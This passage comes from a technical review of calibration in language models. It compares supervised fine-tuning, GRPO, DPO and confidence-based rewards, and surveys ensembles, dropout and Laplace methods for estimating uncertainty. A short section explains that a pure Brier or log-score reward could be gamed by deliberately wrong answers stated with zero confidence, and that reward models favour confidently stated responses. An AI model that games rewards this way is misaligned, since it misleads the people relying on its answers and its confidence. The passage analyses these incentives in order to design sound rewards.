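Yaldiz and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One task was answering multiple-choice commonsense questions from CommonsenseQA, and the other was labeling messages from OpenAI's moderation dataset "Safe" or "Unsafe". They trained on 500 examples per task. They also tested each model on a related dataset it had not trained on. This was OpenBookQA for commonsense and, for moderation, XSTest, which tests for excessive caution.

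Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the decision token, the single letter or word that states the answer. The supervised models produced this token immediately, and the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. Each cell below gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent.

| Test set | Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | None | 67.5 / 29.9 | 77.0 / 21.0 | 80.5 / 16.8 |
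| | SFT | 68.6 / 7.4 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 |
| | GRPO | 73.7 / 24.4 | 81.8 / 17.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | None | 78.8 / 19.0 | 88.4 / 10.7 | 91.6 / 7.2 |
| | SFT | 79.2 / 4.6 | 89.8 / 4.8 | 91.8 / 4.3 |
| | GRPO | 86.2 / 11.5 | 92.8 / 6.7 | 94.4 / 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | None | 82.2 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 24.3 | 81.8 / 17.3 |
| | SFT | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 |
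| | GRPO | 87.8 / 12.2 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | None | 74.9 / 23.0 | 80.9 / 18.2 | 83.6 / 15.5 |
| | SFT | 76.0 / 11.9 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 86.8 / 6.8 |
| | GRPO | 79.8 / 20.2 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

GRPO was more accurate than SFT in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but SFT had lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all 12. On CommonsenseQA, GRPO raised the smallest model's accuracy by 6.2 points and SFT by 1.1, but SFT removed three quarters of the calibration error.

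GRPO lowered ECE in every comparison, mostly because accuracy rose. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the 1.7B model on CommonsenseQA, that sum is 97.4% before training and 98.1% after GRPO. After SFT it is 75.9%, so average confidence was at most 75.9%. Reinforcement learning left these models about as confident as before, while supervised fine-tuning made them much less confident.

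### Why the decision token is almost always certain

Yaldiz and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning could have found better calibrated answers to reward. They sampled 64 responses, including the reasoning, to each training question from the original models and recorded the probability of the decision token. Depending on the model and dataset, that probability was above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, whether or not the decision was right. Training that only raises or lowers the probability of sampled responses therefore has few moderately confident ones to reinforce.

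This explanation is limited, because a correctness reward would not favour moderately confident responses even if the model produced them. Yaldiz and colleagues make a similar point. If a decision token started with a well-calibrated probability of 0.7, each reward for a correct answer would still raise that probability.

To find out why the decision token is so certain, the researchers took questions that the model had answered with near-total confidence and replaced the reasoning for each with text from another question in the same dataset that had led to a different label. The decision changed to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new token again had a probability close to 1. The decision token therefore mostly copies a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Its probability reflects how clearly the text points to a label, and is only weak evidence that the label is right.

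The uncertainty may still show up when the model reasons through the same question several times. Suppose it answers a question 50 times and concludes A in 35 responses and B in 15, each time giving the decision token a probability of 0.99. Only 0.70 of the responses agree on A. Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence by this kind of agreement, over 50 samples. They found that pretrained models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were underconfident, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues found overconfidence in the decision token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak majority.

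### Training the decision token separately

Since the reward cannot correct the decision token, Yaldiz and colleagues removed that token from the GRPO loss and gave it a loss of its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y_d), \qquad \lambda = 0.001$$

Here y_d is the decision token and L_CE is a cross-entropy loss. If the decision is right, its target probability is 1; if it is wrong, every option gets the same target probability. They chose equal probabilities because lowering a wrong decision's probability further could make another option the most probable, and the answer would then contradict the reasoning.

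This target leaves some overconfidence even with perfect training. Take decisions that look alike to the model, of which a share q is right, with K options. The loss is lowest when the confidence equals the average target:

$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

With two options and q = 0.7, that is 0.85. The excess shrinks as the number of options grows, so moderation, which has only two labels, is the harder case.

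| ECE (%) | 1.7B: GRPO → modified | 4B: GRPO → modified | 8B: GRPO → modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 24.4 → 16.0 | 17.0 → 12.9 | 14.8 → 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 11.5 → 5.3 | 6.7 → 1.9 | 4.9 → 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12.2 → 8.7 | 11.0 → 7.1 | 10.7 → 7.1 |
| XSTest | 20.2 → 15.5 | 12.2 → 8.9 | 13.5 → 6.4 |

The modified objective lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons. Its ECE was lower than SFT's in three of them, all on datasets outside the training data. Accuracy stayed close to GRPO's, except that the 4B model lost 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA, which left its accuracy about the same as SFT's.

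Yaldiz and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy on separate examples. Applied to the ordinary GRPO models, it cut ECE on OpenAI Moderation to between 4.1 and 4.9 points, lower than the modified objective achieved alone. On XSTest, it did better than the modified objective for two of the three models. Combining the two methods usually worked best. These results don't show whether the models' confidence distinguishes right decisions from wrong ones, because the paper reports only calibration measures.

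### Why supervised fine-tuning helped here

Supervised fine-tuning made models more overconfident in the experiments by Balabanov and Linander and by Wang and colleagues. The most important difference from the Qwen3 experiment is probably the starting model. The smallest Qwen3 model began with a confidence near 97% and an accuracy of 67% on CommonsenseQA. A model this overconfident has a very high log loss, which training can quickly lower by reducing the model's confidence. Balabanov and Linander started from a Mistral model that had only been pretrained and had less excess confidence to lose.

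The length of training also differs. Supervised training of the Qwen3 models lasted about 80 updates, with 500 examples, 32 per update, over five epochs. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy level off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, although their steps may not have been the same size. Yaldiz and colleagues also kept the checkpoint that performed best on the test set, which could hide any overconfidence that developed later. The number of examples explains less of the difference, because Balabanov and Linander's runs on about 400 questions overfitted early, although those runs lasted ten epochs.

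The absence of reasoning may also have made the supervised models less overconfident. They had no written conclusion to copy, so their decision token could reflect some doubt about the answer. Separating the effect of the training objective from that of the reasoning would require training the same model with a correctness reward and no reasoning, or with log loss on complete reasoning texts.

*Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and a preference method. SFT lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034, while the other two made confidence less reliable. But the model's earlier training had ended with GRPO, so the result shows that SFT can improve calibration after reinforcement learning, but not how each method would affect a model that was already calibrated.

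In two other experiments, the models' confidence had more room to rise at the start. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, and its average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of contest problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its ECE due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362 even though accuracy improved. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked the Tülu 3 models from pretraining through each later stage. The share of answers that were confident errors rose from 0.28% to 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) increased it further.

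A model trained with reinforcement learning can still have a confidence score that ranks its finished answers well. Li, Du and colleagues (*Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, 2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems, one with SFT and one with GRPO. Their score measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. Before any reasoning, the score's AUROC for predicting which problems the model would solve was only 0.32 for the GRPO model, worse than guessing, and 0.53 for the SFT model. After the reasoning, keeping the most confident tenth of the GRPO model's responses and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the SFT model's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. A supervisor choosing among finished responses might therefore prefer the GRPO model's score, even if that model's confidence is too high on average.

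### Training on human preferences

Many chat models are also trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report recorded a higher ECE after this training. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that the report did not analyse the cause.

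Early studies disagreed about which training stage was responsible for overconfidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning did most of the damage to calibration and that RLHF afterwards changed little. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that RLHF models stated high confidence on five datasets, and that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence. A language model trained on such a reward can raise its score by stating high confidence.

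Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the model being trained, π_ref the model before this stage, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens. Nothing in it ties the probability of the preferred response to how often such responses are correct.

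Newer evidence suggests that this stage is a source of overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a pretrained Mistral 7B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two models were better calibrated. The 2023 result may differ because its models had already lost much of their calibration during instruction tuning. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), further supervised training on questions from a specific field reduced the overconfidence, but calibration became harder to maintain with longer training for accuracy.

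### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

A reward can depend on confidence if the model has to state one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

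$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p, and at that point the expected reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

A model rewarded only by the Brier score could earn the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive with the Brier score but not with the log score. With the log score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The wrong answer earns more whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being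 right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model would often lack the information it needed. All the ECE values below are calculated from the model's stated confidence, and the last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

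| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) added up to 1, so it must have stated a confidence of about 100% on nearly every question. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding a Brier term to the reward, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and correctness, raised AUROC to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The improvement came mainly from the reward, because telling the model trained on correctness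 alone to analyse its uncertainty only lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. On mathematics, the Brier term cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Calibration error remained large on unfamiliar datasets, where a separate classifier came close to matching the model trained with the Brier term.

Damani and colleagues also tested token probability in the model trained on correctness. Its ECE was 0.36, which they attribute, much as Yaldiz and colleagues do, to the model usually committing to an answer while reasoning. But its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, the highest of any method they tried, so the answer's token probabilities still carried some information about which answers were wrong. On mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.52.

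Researchers disagree about whether the Brier term lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that it did on AIME 2024, and they prove that when a model is overconfident, the update that improves accuracy partly works against the one that improves calibration. This is compatible with the argument above, which is about the best possible model rather than how training reaches it. Their method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and uses each reward to update only the tokens in that part. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

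The training algorithm can also leave a model poorly calibrated even when the reward favors calibrated predictions. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), models predicted the chance of an event and were rewarded with the log score of their prediction. When predicting the outcomes of real gene experiments, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.29 after training with GRPO. Its ECE was 0.04 or less with two other algorithms or when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and its accuracy was nearly the same.

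Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model samples two predictions, 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 scores higher by 0.29. If it doesn't, 0.8 scores lower by 0.69. On average, these differences almost cancel (0.7 × 0.29 − 0.3 × 0.69 ≈ −0.01). After the division, both differences have the same size, and 0.8 scores higher 70% of the time, so training favours it. The same happens with 0.8 and 0.9, and the predictions drift towards certainty. Damani and colleagues obtained good calibration with a modified GRPO, perhaps because their groups mixed right and wrong answers, whereas here a single outcome determines the score of every prediction in the group.

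Nearly all these experiments reward a single answer to a question. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) extends the idea to an agent that acts over several turns, and compares the agent's belief before acting with the outcome a checker reports. Both performance and calibration improved, but the most common kind of miscalibration differed between single answers and multi-turn tasks. A correction that works for exam questions may therefore fail to fix the most common error in multi-turn tasks.

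## How do ensembles and dropout produce an uncertainty estimate?

The changes to training described so far adjust the confidence of a single model. Ensembles and dropout compute each prediction several times with different weights and average the results. A small training set often doesn't determine the answer to a new question, so different weights can fit the training data equally well and still give different answers, a disagreement that can't be seen from a single set of weights.

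In Bayesian terms, one starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights W before training. The training data D turn it into a posterior, p(W | D), which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for an input x is the average over the posterior, and in practice one approximates it with M samples of the weights:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,W)\,p(W\mid D)\,dW\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,W_m)$$

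Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network with billions of weights. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the samples.

Ensembles and dropout average probabilities rather than logits, and this affects the resulting confidence. Suppose one set of weights gives the first of two options log-odds of 6 and another gives it −2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.998 and 0.119, which average to 0.56. Averaging the log-odds first would give 2, or a confidence of 0.88, and hide most of the disagreement.

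When predictions from several sets of weights are averaged, the top probability of the result can't exceed the average of their individual top probabilities, and it is lower when the sets favour different options. This is how averaging reduces overconfidence, but it can also make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard procedure:

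1. Choose the number of networks, M. They recommend five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule such as log loss.
4. For a new input, compute the probabilities from each network and average them with equal weight.

They also describe an optional step, which adds training examples altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

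An ensemble works best when its members are accurate but make different mistakes. An older way to make them differ is to train each one on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, because the chance of never drawing a given example in N draws from N examples is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on these samples made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and data order provided enough variety.

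Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) treats the members as samples from the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present the method as a non-Bayesian alternative. Their reason is that Bayesian averaging is meant to identify the single best model, while an ensemble combines several models and can help even when none of them is right. The second description seems safer, because ordinary training searches for weights with a low loss, and nothing in the four steps makes it reach weights in proportion to their posterior probability.

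An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much computation and storage as one network, which is a serious problem for language models. *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) gives the size of LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion weights, as 25 GB, so five fully fine-tuned copies would take up 125 GB. Fine-tuning also removes one source of variety, since every copy starts from the same pretrained weights.

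### LoRA ensembles

A LoRA ensemble avoids both problems by keeping one copy of the pretrained weights W* and training only small additions to them. For each weight matrix, member m uses

$$W_m = W^* + \alpha B_m A_m$$

where α is a constant and B_m and A_m are narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The procedure is:

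1. Load the pretrained model and freeze its weights.
2. For each member, set A_m to random values and B_m to zero.
3. Train each adapter separately on the same data, in a different random order.
4. For a new input, run the model once with each adapter and average the probabilities.

Because B_m starts at zero, every member initially makes the same predictions as the pretrained model. The members start to differ at the first update because the gradient of the loss with respect to B_m depends on the random values in A_m. On CommonsenseQA, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found that either random starting values or random data order alone produced enough variety for averaging to help. Data order contributed more, although they caution that the two effects are hard to separate. The benefit of averaging could disappear when they stopped training very early or strongly penalized departures from the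 pretrained model's predictions, because the members then stayed too similar.

An adapter for LLaMA-13B takes up 30 MB, so five adapters add only 150 MB to the 25 GB model. Loading one takes 0.1 seconds, compared with about six seconds for the full model. But each adapter still needs its own pass through the network. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested methods that run ten samples one after another and average the results. These methods had nearly the same peak memory as a single adapter, but all were much slower.

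Processing the members together saves time but uses some extra memory. Mühlematter and colleagues did this for an image classifier with 16 members. Compared with 16 separate networks, their version used about a fourteenth of the parameters and a ninth of the memory for prediction, and it was over five times faster for single images. Training took about as long.

Since the pretrained weights W* are the same in every member, a LoRA ensemble captures only uncertainty about the adapters. If the pretrained model has learned something false and fine-tuning doesn't correct it, all the members are likely to repeat the error.

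### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on to estimate uncertainty:

1. Train one model with dropout.
2. For a new input, draw a random set of units to switch off and compute the probabilities.
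3. Repeat this T times, with a new random set each time.
4. Average the T sets of probabilities.

Monte Carlo dropout requires only one training run and no extra stored weights. Prediction takes T passes through the network, which can run at the same time if the hardware allows it. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison used this method to estimate their gridworld adviser's uncertainty.

### When dropout approximates a posterior

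Switching off random units is the same as setting random columns of the weight matrices to zero. Dropout therefore defines a distribution over weights, q(W). A standard way to fit such a distribution to a posterior is to minimize

$$-\int q(W)\log p(Y\mid X,W)\,dW+\text{KL}\bigl(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\bigr)$$

where X and Y are the training inputs and answers, p(W) is the prior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards weights that fit the data with random units missing. If one estimates it with a single random set of units per training example, it becomes the usual dropout loss. The second term is approximately weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Gal and Ghahramani conclude that anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay has already fitted q to a posterior, and that random passes at test time are samples from it. The posterior belongs to a deep Gaussian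 process, a probability distribution over functions.

The result assumes dropout before every weight layer and weight decay whose strength matches the prior. Even then, q can be a poor approximation of the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that a posterior has to depend on the training data, but developers often choose the dropout rate without using the data. They find it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

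How much a prediction varies under dropout depends on the dropout rate and on how the network computes the prediction, which may have little to do with how well the data support it. Suppose two networks both give a prediction log-odds of 4, a confidence of 0.982, with dropout off. Dropout then removes each unit in the last layer with probability 0.1 and scales up the rest to compensate. If 100 units each contribute 0.04 in the first network, its log-odds vary between passes with a standard deviation of 0.13, so confidence mostly stays between 0.980 and 0.984. If one unit contributes all 4 in the second, confidence falls to 0.5 in about a tenth of the passes.

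Fine-tuned language models often don't meet the conditions for the Bayesian interpretation. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph applied dropout only to the input of the LoRA adapter, so the pretrained part of each layer received its full input and only the adapter's correction varied between passes. At best, q then approximates a posterior over the adapter's weights, with the pretrained weights treated as known. If the correction is small compared with the pretrained output, the predictions may hardly vary.

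If fine-tuning used no dropout, turning it on afterwards still produces varied predictions, but the network was never trained to perform the task with units missing. The variation shows how sensitive the model is to losing units, and the Bayesian argument does not justify treating it as a posterior. Dropout during pretraining may make the model less sensitive, but it does not fit q to the new task. A model pretrained without dropout and fine-tuned with it has only the short fine-tuning stage to adapt to missing units. Uncertainty estimates from such models could still be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but this has to be tested.

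### Laplace approximation over the adapter

A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on the trained weights. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied it to LoRA adapters and called the method Laplace-LoRA:

1. Fine-tune one adapter as usual to get the weights θ̂.
2. Estimate how sharply the loss curves upward around θ̂ in each direction.
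3. Use this curvature to set the spread of the Gaussian.
4. Calculate how that spread affects the logits for a new input, sample logits accordingly, convert each sample to probabilities and average them.

With a Gaussian prior of precision λ (the inverse of its variance) and curvature F, the approximate posterior is

$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal{N}\bigl(\hat\theta,\;(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr)$$

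where I is the identity matrix. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights don't interact. A weight with a curvature of 99 has a standard deviation of 0.1, because moving it would quickly worsen the fit. A weight with zero curvature has a standard deviation of 1, the same as under the prior, because the data contain no information about it.

The method treats the logits as a linear function of the adapter weights near θ̂. Since the weights have a Gaussian distribution, the logits do too, with covariance JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights and J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. For example, a two-option answer with log-odds of 4.39 has a confidence of 0.988. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 3, averaging over them lowers the confidence to about 0.90, but the same option remains the more likely one.

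The exact curvature matrix is too large to store, since the roughly six million adapter weights in Llama 2 7B would give it about 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate curvature from the slopes of the log-probabilities (the Fisher information), treat each layer separately, and represent each layer's matrix as a product of two smaller ones. This keeps some correlations between weights within a layer. A simpler version that ignored all correlations did not consistently improve calibration. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same approximations at a fixed checkpoint, without training an adapter.

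The Gaussian can also be a poor match for the posterior. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a competing method, describes the approximation as accurate near the trained weights but potentially poor where curvature is high. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that very small training sets give a bad estimate of the curvature. But λ can be chosen using the training data alone, which leaves more examples for training.

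Yang and colleagues measured 1–5% more memory use when fitting the approximation than in ordinary LoRA training, and they estimate that fitting takes about 1% more time if one calculates the curvature only once. Prediction requires more computing resources. Samplawski and colleagues found that memory use grew much faster with model size than for any other method they tested, and that predictions took longer than with a single adapter, probably because J requires slopes for every option and every new input.

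Other methods place a Gaussian over the adapter weights. BLoB learns the spread during training. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this requires 1.4 times as many trainable parameters as ordinary LoRA, while Laplace adds none. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to a trained adapter. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance, so the amount of uncertainty depends partly on that tolerance.

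The table compares the costs for LLaMA-13B, using the file sizes from Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph.

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | One run | 25.03 GB | One pass |
| Deep ensemble, five members | Five full runs | 125 GB | Five passes |
| LoRA ensemble, five members | Five adapter runs | 25.15 GB | Five passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One adapter run with dropout | 25.03 GB | T passes |
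| Laplace-LoRA | One adapter run, then the curvature | 25.03 GB plus the curvature matrices | One pass plus slopes for every option |

An agent pays the prediction cost at every step. With ten passes per decision, a 50-step task takes 500 passes instead of 50.

### Splitting the entropy

Averaging gives one distribution, but the individual predictions also show whether its uncertainty comes from disagreement. Let p_m be the distribution from member m, or from one dropout pass or Laplace sample, and let p̄ be the average of all M distributions. The total entropy is

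$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p_{m,k}\log\bar p_k$$

Replacing log p̄_k with log p_{m,k} − log(p_{m,k}/p̄_k) splits this into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first part is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which measures how much knowing the member would reduce uncertainty about the answer. It is never negative and can't exceed log M, where M is the number of members, so with two members it is at most 0.693.

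Here are three cases with two members and two options, using natural logarithms:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average, so total entropy can't distinguish them. When both members give (0.5, 0.5), the two options may really be equally good, such as two moves on equally short routes. When one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the training data don't determine which option is better, and more examples might settle it. Samplawski and colleagues apply this idea by choosing the examples with the highest disagreement to label next.

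Balabanov and Linander treated the average entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. This works only if the members represent the range of weights that fit the data. Two members that have learned nothing about a subject can both give (0.5, 0.5), and the formula then counts this uncertainty as aleatoric even though more data would reduce it. This may be why many wrong science answers in their experiment had high entropy but low mutual information.

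If the second option is correct in the bottom row, both members are confidently wrong, yet every measure in the row is close to its minimum. Any threshold that flagged this error would also flag nearly every correct answer. Adding members helps only if some of them disagree. If one of five members gave (0.01, 0.99) and the others gave (0.99, 0.01), the mutual information would rise to 0.45. But LoRA adapters trained on the same wrong label may all learn it, and dropout passes have even more in common because they all use the same trained weights.

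Lin and colleagues note that methods for separating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often assume independent examples drawn from the same distribution. That assumption generally fails for agents, because an agent's actions determine its later inputs.

### Sampling several answers from one model

One can also keep the weights fixed, sample several answers from the model and measure how well they agree. Geng and colleagues call this consistency-based estimation. It needs only the answers, so it works with models whose weights and probabilities are not public, but it doesn't show what other weights would have predicted.

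For a single choice from a fixed list, sampling repeatedly from one model adds no information beyond the probabilities it already assigns. If the model gives one action a probability of 0.9, about 90 of 100 sampled answers will choose it. When two ensemble members confidently favor different actions, sampling from only one would make the choice look nearly certain, because the samples would leave out the other member's prediction.

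Sampling is more informative when the model reasons before it answers. In the earlier example, 35 of 50 responses concluded A and 15 concluded B, each with a probability of 0.99. With two options, applying the entropy formula to these 50 distributions gives a mutual information of 0.56, although the weights never changed. Here the mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning text. That can be a useful warning, but it isn't evidence that different weights would produce different answers.

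If each member of an ensemble writes its own reasoning, the members' predictions can differ because of the reasoning as well as the weights. To isolate the effect of the weights in a sequential task, one has to give every member the same history and reasoning, and compare the probabilities they assign to the same list of actions. If the members act separately, they soon face different situations, and their predictions can differ even if they would agree in the same situation.

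## Does an ensemble give a better estimate than dropout?

When both average the same number of predictions, a LoRA ensemble is usually better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout and about equally accurate, though the difference in calibration is often small on current models. Temperature scaling, which rescales a single model's logits by one number, usually has a lower ECE than either and needs one pass per prediction instead of ten. Most of this evidence comes from single-answer classification, not sequential tasks.

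### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison of an ensemble with dropout uses the same base model, fine-tuning data, number of forward passes per prediction and total amount of training for both. Matching both passes and training is hard because ten ensemble members need ten training runs to make ten passes, while dropout can make ten passes after one training run. With ten passes each, the ensemble gets ten times as much training as dropout unless experimenters train each member for only a tenth as long.

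Published comparisons often give the methods different numbers of forward passes. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) compares an ensemble of three models with 20 dropout passes. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares the resources needed for prediction at four samples per method, but its accuracy and calibration results use four samples for its own method and ten for BLoB. It also reports that dropout takes four times as long to train as plain LoRA, although standard dropout needs only one training run. For ensembles, it reports three times the peak memory in training, presumably because it assumes that all members are in memory together. Training the LoRA adapters one after another avoids that extra memory use.

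The comparison should also include temperature scaling, a baseline that takes little compute and fits a single number. Any method that flattens an overconfident model's probabilities will look good beside the uncorrected model, so only this baseline can show whether using ten predictions works better than fitting one number.

With two options, a temperature never changes the order of the confidences, so it can't improve AUROC, whereas averaging over different weights can change the order and so can improve it. The main comparisons on language models report ECE, log loss and the Brier score, but not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so this possible advantage of ensembles remains largely unmeasured.

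### Ten predictions each on Qwen3

Samplawski and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same training data and ten samples or ensemble members for each method. They applied dropout to the LoRA adapter at a rate of 0.1. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*, reran these baselines on two models with four billion parameters each. One answered science questions from OpenBookQA, and the other yes/no questions about medical images from SLAKE. The table gives averages over four repetitions.

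| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | Log loss | ECE | SLAKE accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 91.4% | 0.617 | 0.070 | 89.2% | 1.070 | 0.103 |
| One adapter, temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.293 | 0.031 | 89.2% | 0.278 | 0.036 |
| Dropout | 91.3% | 0.545 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 0.832 | 0.098 |
| LoRA ensemble | 91.6% | 0.459 | 0.058 | 90.0% | 0.660 | 0.084 |
| Laplace | 91.9% | 0.317 | 0.093 | 89.4% | 0.283 | 0.066 |
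| Training-free noise (TFB) | 91.1% | 0.441 | 0.049 | 89.2% | 0.701 | 0.090 |
| BLoB | 90.8% | 0.299 | 0.028 | 88.9% | 0.242 | 0.021 |
| ScalaBL | 90.9% | 0.285 | 0.035 | 89.2% | 0.254 | 0.035 |

BLoB and ScalaBL are variational adapters, which learn a distribution over some of the adapter's weights during fine-tuning. ScalaBL learns only as many spread values per layer as the adapter's rank, far fewer than BLoB.

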